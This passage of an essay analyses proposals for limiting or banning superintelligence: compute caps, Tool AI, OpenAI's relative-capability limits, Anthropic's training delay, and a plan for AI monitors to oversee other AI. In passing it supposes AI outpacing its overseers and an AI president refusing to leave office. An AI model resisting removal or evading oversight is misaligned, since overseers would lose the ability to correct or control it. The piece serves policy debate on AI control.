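Only the last has the combination Aguirre would forbid. He argues that this combination is what makes people so effective, and that it would let machines replace them entirely. He also thinks people could not control an AI that exceeded them in all three respects, because they could not understand or predict it.

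To enforce the limit, he would start with the computing power AI needs. Developers would have to measure and report how much they use. Governments would then cap how much anyone could use to train a model, which limits how capable it becomes, and to run it, which limits how fast it operates. Specialised AI chips could have security features that enforce the caps, much as phones have features that stop thieves from using them. Only a handful of companies make these chips, so inspectors could concentrate on their factories and customers.

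Developers whose AI combined all three properties would also face strict liability, so they would have to pay for any harm it caused even if they had been careful. Developers of more limited systems could be exempt. The most dangerous systems would need extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before anyone could build them.

A fixed cap on computing power would weaken as methods improved. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved each year, then after ten years a developer could do within the cap what would once have taken about 1,000 times the cap. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap or restrict research into better methods, which is much harder to detect than a data centre.

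Users could also make a permitted tool autonomous by writing a short program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step and carries out the answer. Even without autonomy, an AI adviser can have enormous influence, for example if a finance minister signs every budget it drafts. Aguirre's rule would therefore have to cover how people use AI as well as how companies build it.

He would still allow powerful "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three properties and stays under human control. He expects such tools to transform medicine, speed up science and improve education. If he is right, this weakens Bostrom's argument for haste, because new medicine from these tools would reduce the number of lives lost by waiting for superintelligence.

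Aguirre does not insist on a permanent ban either. People might one day choose to build more independent systems, perhaps wise benefactors, but he wants humanity as a whole to make that decision after it has learned how to build them safely.

### The signed calls for a ban

The best-known call for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Aguirre's institute organised in October 2025. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and Steve Wozniak. A month earlier, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* had asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that no AI should be allowed to do.

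The statement would reverse the burden of proof. Today, companies can generally continue their work unless someone shows that it is too dangerous. Under the statement, nobody could build superintelligence until its supporters had shown that it was safe and won over the public.

A law against building superintelligence would have to stop developers at some measurable point well before they built it, because a company might not know that it had done so until afterwards. One reader of the online magazine Persuasion, discussing a proposed moratorium, pointed out that somebody would still have to decide which abilities count as dangerous and who may enforce the limits.

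### Dean Ball and the "silent consensus"

Supporters of a ban generally expect superintelligence to end human control, but Dean Ball thinks people can stay in charge of their institutions even if AI surpasses them. Ball, who now leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policies, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). He told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in an interview that some form of superintelligence would very likely arrive within 20 years.

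In a lecture at Harvard, OpenAI executive Dean Ball said the AI industry takes it for granted that AI will become better than people at running companies and governments, and will take control of more and more of them (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He said people in the industry agree on this because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Ball adapted the lecture into an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), which gives his own views and not necessarily OpenAI's.

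Ball despises this consensus and refuses to give up "human primacy". He also thinks its supporters have overestimated how quickly AI displaces people. He argues that if someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted much more unemployment and disempowerment than there has been.

This is some evidence that ability doesn't turn directly into power. A company may not trust an AI with its accounts, or may need a person to take responsibility if something goes wrong. But Ball is guessing what people would have predicted, and the delay may not last. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages are near their peak shortly before they collapse. Today's labour market is also weak evidence about AI that greatly exceeds people at practically everything.

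Ball acknowledges that he could be wrong. If autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors, he said, "many foundational tenets of liberalism" might have to be abandoned. Two freight companies might use the same AI, but one has human managers who approve every contract, while the other has no managers and answers customers in seconds. If companies like the second kept winning in one industry after another, Ball's case would look much weaker.

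Such a test would have to rule out other explanations. The company without managers might be winning because it pays no payroll taxes, or because nobody is liable for its mistakes, and a government could change both. The warning might also come late, because by the time autonomous companies were clearly winning, they might pay so much of a country's tax that its government would hesitate to restrain them.

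Ball complains that the industry lacks a positive vision of future institutions. He hopes people will use AI to expand their abilities instead of surrendering control to it. That aim is attractive, but people could pursue it only if they could keep up with companies that left humans out.

### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, set out the company's position in *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that keeping people in control is a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they committed never to build superintelligence if it would mean surrendering humanity's control over its future. They think every leading AI company should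 be willing to promise the same.

They would limit even a perfectly aligned AI, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This is a significant concession to people who think alignment is not enough. As Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports, Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on common limits. They propose two standards:

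1. There should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable.
2. Before passing each new threshold of capability, developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards.

Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too dismissive of the second standard, which could stop a developer if someone other than the developer judged the safeguards. But the first standard sets no level at which anyone must stop, and it could undermine itself if human ability includes what people can do with AI's help.

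Suppose a rule allows AI to be at most twice as capable as people, and people working with the best AI are 75% as capable as it is. Each new AI then makes people more capable, which permits an AI 1.5 times as capable as the last (2 × 0.75). After ten rounds, the limit would be about 58 times as high, though people without AI would be no more capable than before. To keep people in control if the AI stopped cooperating, the limit would have to be based on what they can do without its help.

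Downes also notes that OpenAI refers to perplexity as a way to measure progress. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about what comes next in a text. A model that consistently gives the correct next word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to one half lowers the perplexity to 2. Regulators could use perplexity to track how fast models improve. But language models have long been better than people at guessing the next word, so a perplexity score cannot show how far a model exceeds people at planning or persuasion.

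It is also unclear who would set the limits. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, called for people around the world to democratically decide the bounds for AI systems, but admitted that the company did not yet know how to arrange this. OpenAI's *Our principles* expects that the company will at times have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before it goes further.

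Anthropic announced more specific measures the same day. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei wrote that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

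The training delay probably gives the rest of the world much less than six extra weeks, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its rivals haven't stopped. The delay may still be useful if Anthropic uses it to make its models harder to steal or to find a fault before training begins. Amodei also wants legislation, which could slow the rivals too. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions Amodei's five-part vision for that legislation.

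### Is every other plan a handover?

Mowshowitz praises OpenAI's statement but doubts that it amounts to a plan. He thinks that once superintelligence exists, every alternative to handover is either worse or too unstable to last. The only plan he knows that avoids these outcomes is not to build superintelligence.

His worry is understandable even if the AI is perfectly obedient. If a few people command it, everyone else may live under tyranny. If many people each command their own AI, those who let their AIs act without asking will move faster than those who check every decision, and competition will push the others to do the same. If people agree to keep their AIs weak, anyone who secretly builds a stronger one may gain power over the rest. Alexander's milder versions of handover face similar problems, because voters would need some way to remove an AI president that refused to leave office.

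Mowshowitz adds that nobody has good reason to think they could align a superintelligence. He argues that it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build one if people don't have a good plan even for an aligned one. Amodei rejects handover, but a company can sincerely oppose an outcome and still have no way to prevent it.

The best reply comes from Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI. As Mowshowitz describes it, Barak wants people to use AI to monitor and control other AI. Aligned AIs would stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. People would not have to understand everything a superintelligence did, just as company directors can supervise engineers whose work they could not do themselves.

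The plan works only if oversight keeps up with AI's capability. Suppose people and their monitoring systems can at first oversee AI twice as capable as today's. If AI's capability grows by 50% a year and their ability to oversee it grows by 30%, they will lose control in a little under five years. If both grew by 30% a year, they would keep control. Barak himself thinks that people would quickly lose control on the current path. Mowshowitz observes that the plan requires a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

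Slow AI development might be hard to sustain. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a forum discussion of the proposal *AI 2040*, one reader objects that people could not run millions of AIs as capable as top human experts for 14 years without producing superintelligence. He expects it would take only a few years. A cap would therefore have to restrict research done by AIs, even research that seemed likely to lead to new medicines.

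Barak's plan also leaves people dependent on the aligned AIs that do the monitoring. People remain in control if they can switch these AIs off and manage without them. Otherwise, the AIs are guardians that nobody can dismiss, and the result is benevolent rule.

Mowshowitz's preferred option, a ban, could also be unstable, because it can fail. If inspectors catch a company breaking the ban before it finishes training its model, they can still shut it down, but people who discover that they have lost control of a superintelligence may be unable to stop it. However, if a secret project succeeded, whoever was most willing to break the law might control the world's first superintelligence, with no careful company close to building one too. A ban is therefore safer only if inspectors would probably find such a project in time.

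### What each option needs in order to last

| Option | Who has to cooperate | What somebody must be able to check | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Every state that could build it | Whether anyone is training a forbidden model in secret | Cheap training, or a war in which states abandon the ban |
| Tool AI with computing caps | Chip makers, data centres and users | How much computing power a model uses, and whether it acts by itself | More efficient methods |
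| Limits relative to people | All leading developers, and a body that can overrule them | How AI compares with people who have no AI to help them | Commercial pressure to loosen the limits |
| Pacing by one company | That company and its investors | Whether the company has fixed its safety problems | Rivals that overtake it |
| Human control with AI monitors | Developers and governments | Whether the monitors are loyal and can keep up | Progress that outruns oversight |

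A ban or a cap would be much easier to enforce while building a superintelligence takes huge data centres, because inspectors can find those without watching ordinary people. If a home computer were ever enough, a government might have to monitor everyone, as in Tegmark's 1984 scenario. People would then avoid rule by AI but live under a human tyranny. It therefore makes sense to agree on limits while computing power is still expensive and only a few companies make the chips.

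Governments would also need to know how much of the work of building AI is already automated. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI for dangerous behaviour, wants companies' automation of this work reported to the government. Without this information, a government might not learn that a company's human researchers were only watching the work until they could no longer step in.

None of these options would prevent irrelevance by itself. A country could ban superintelligence and still use narrower machines to replace its workers and police, so that its rulers no longer needed the public. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks that outcome is avoidable. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?* lists four steps he recommends: tracking AI's influence, regulating it, helping people organise and advocate for themselves, and learning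 how to steer civilisation. Helping people organise may be the most urgent, because workers lose their bargaining power once machines have replaced them.
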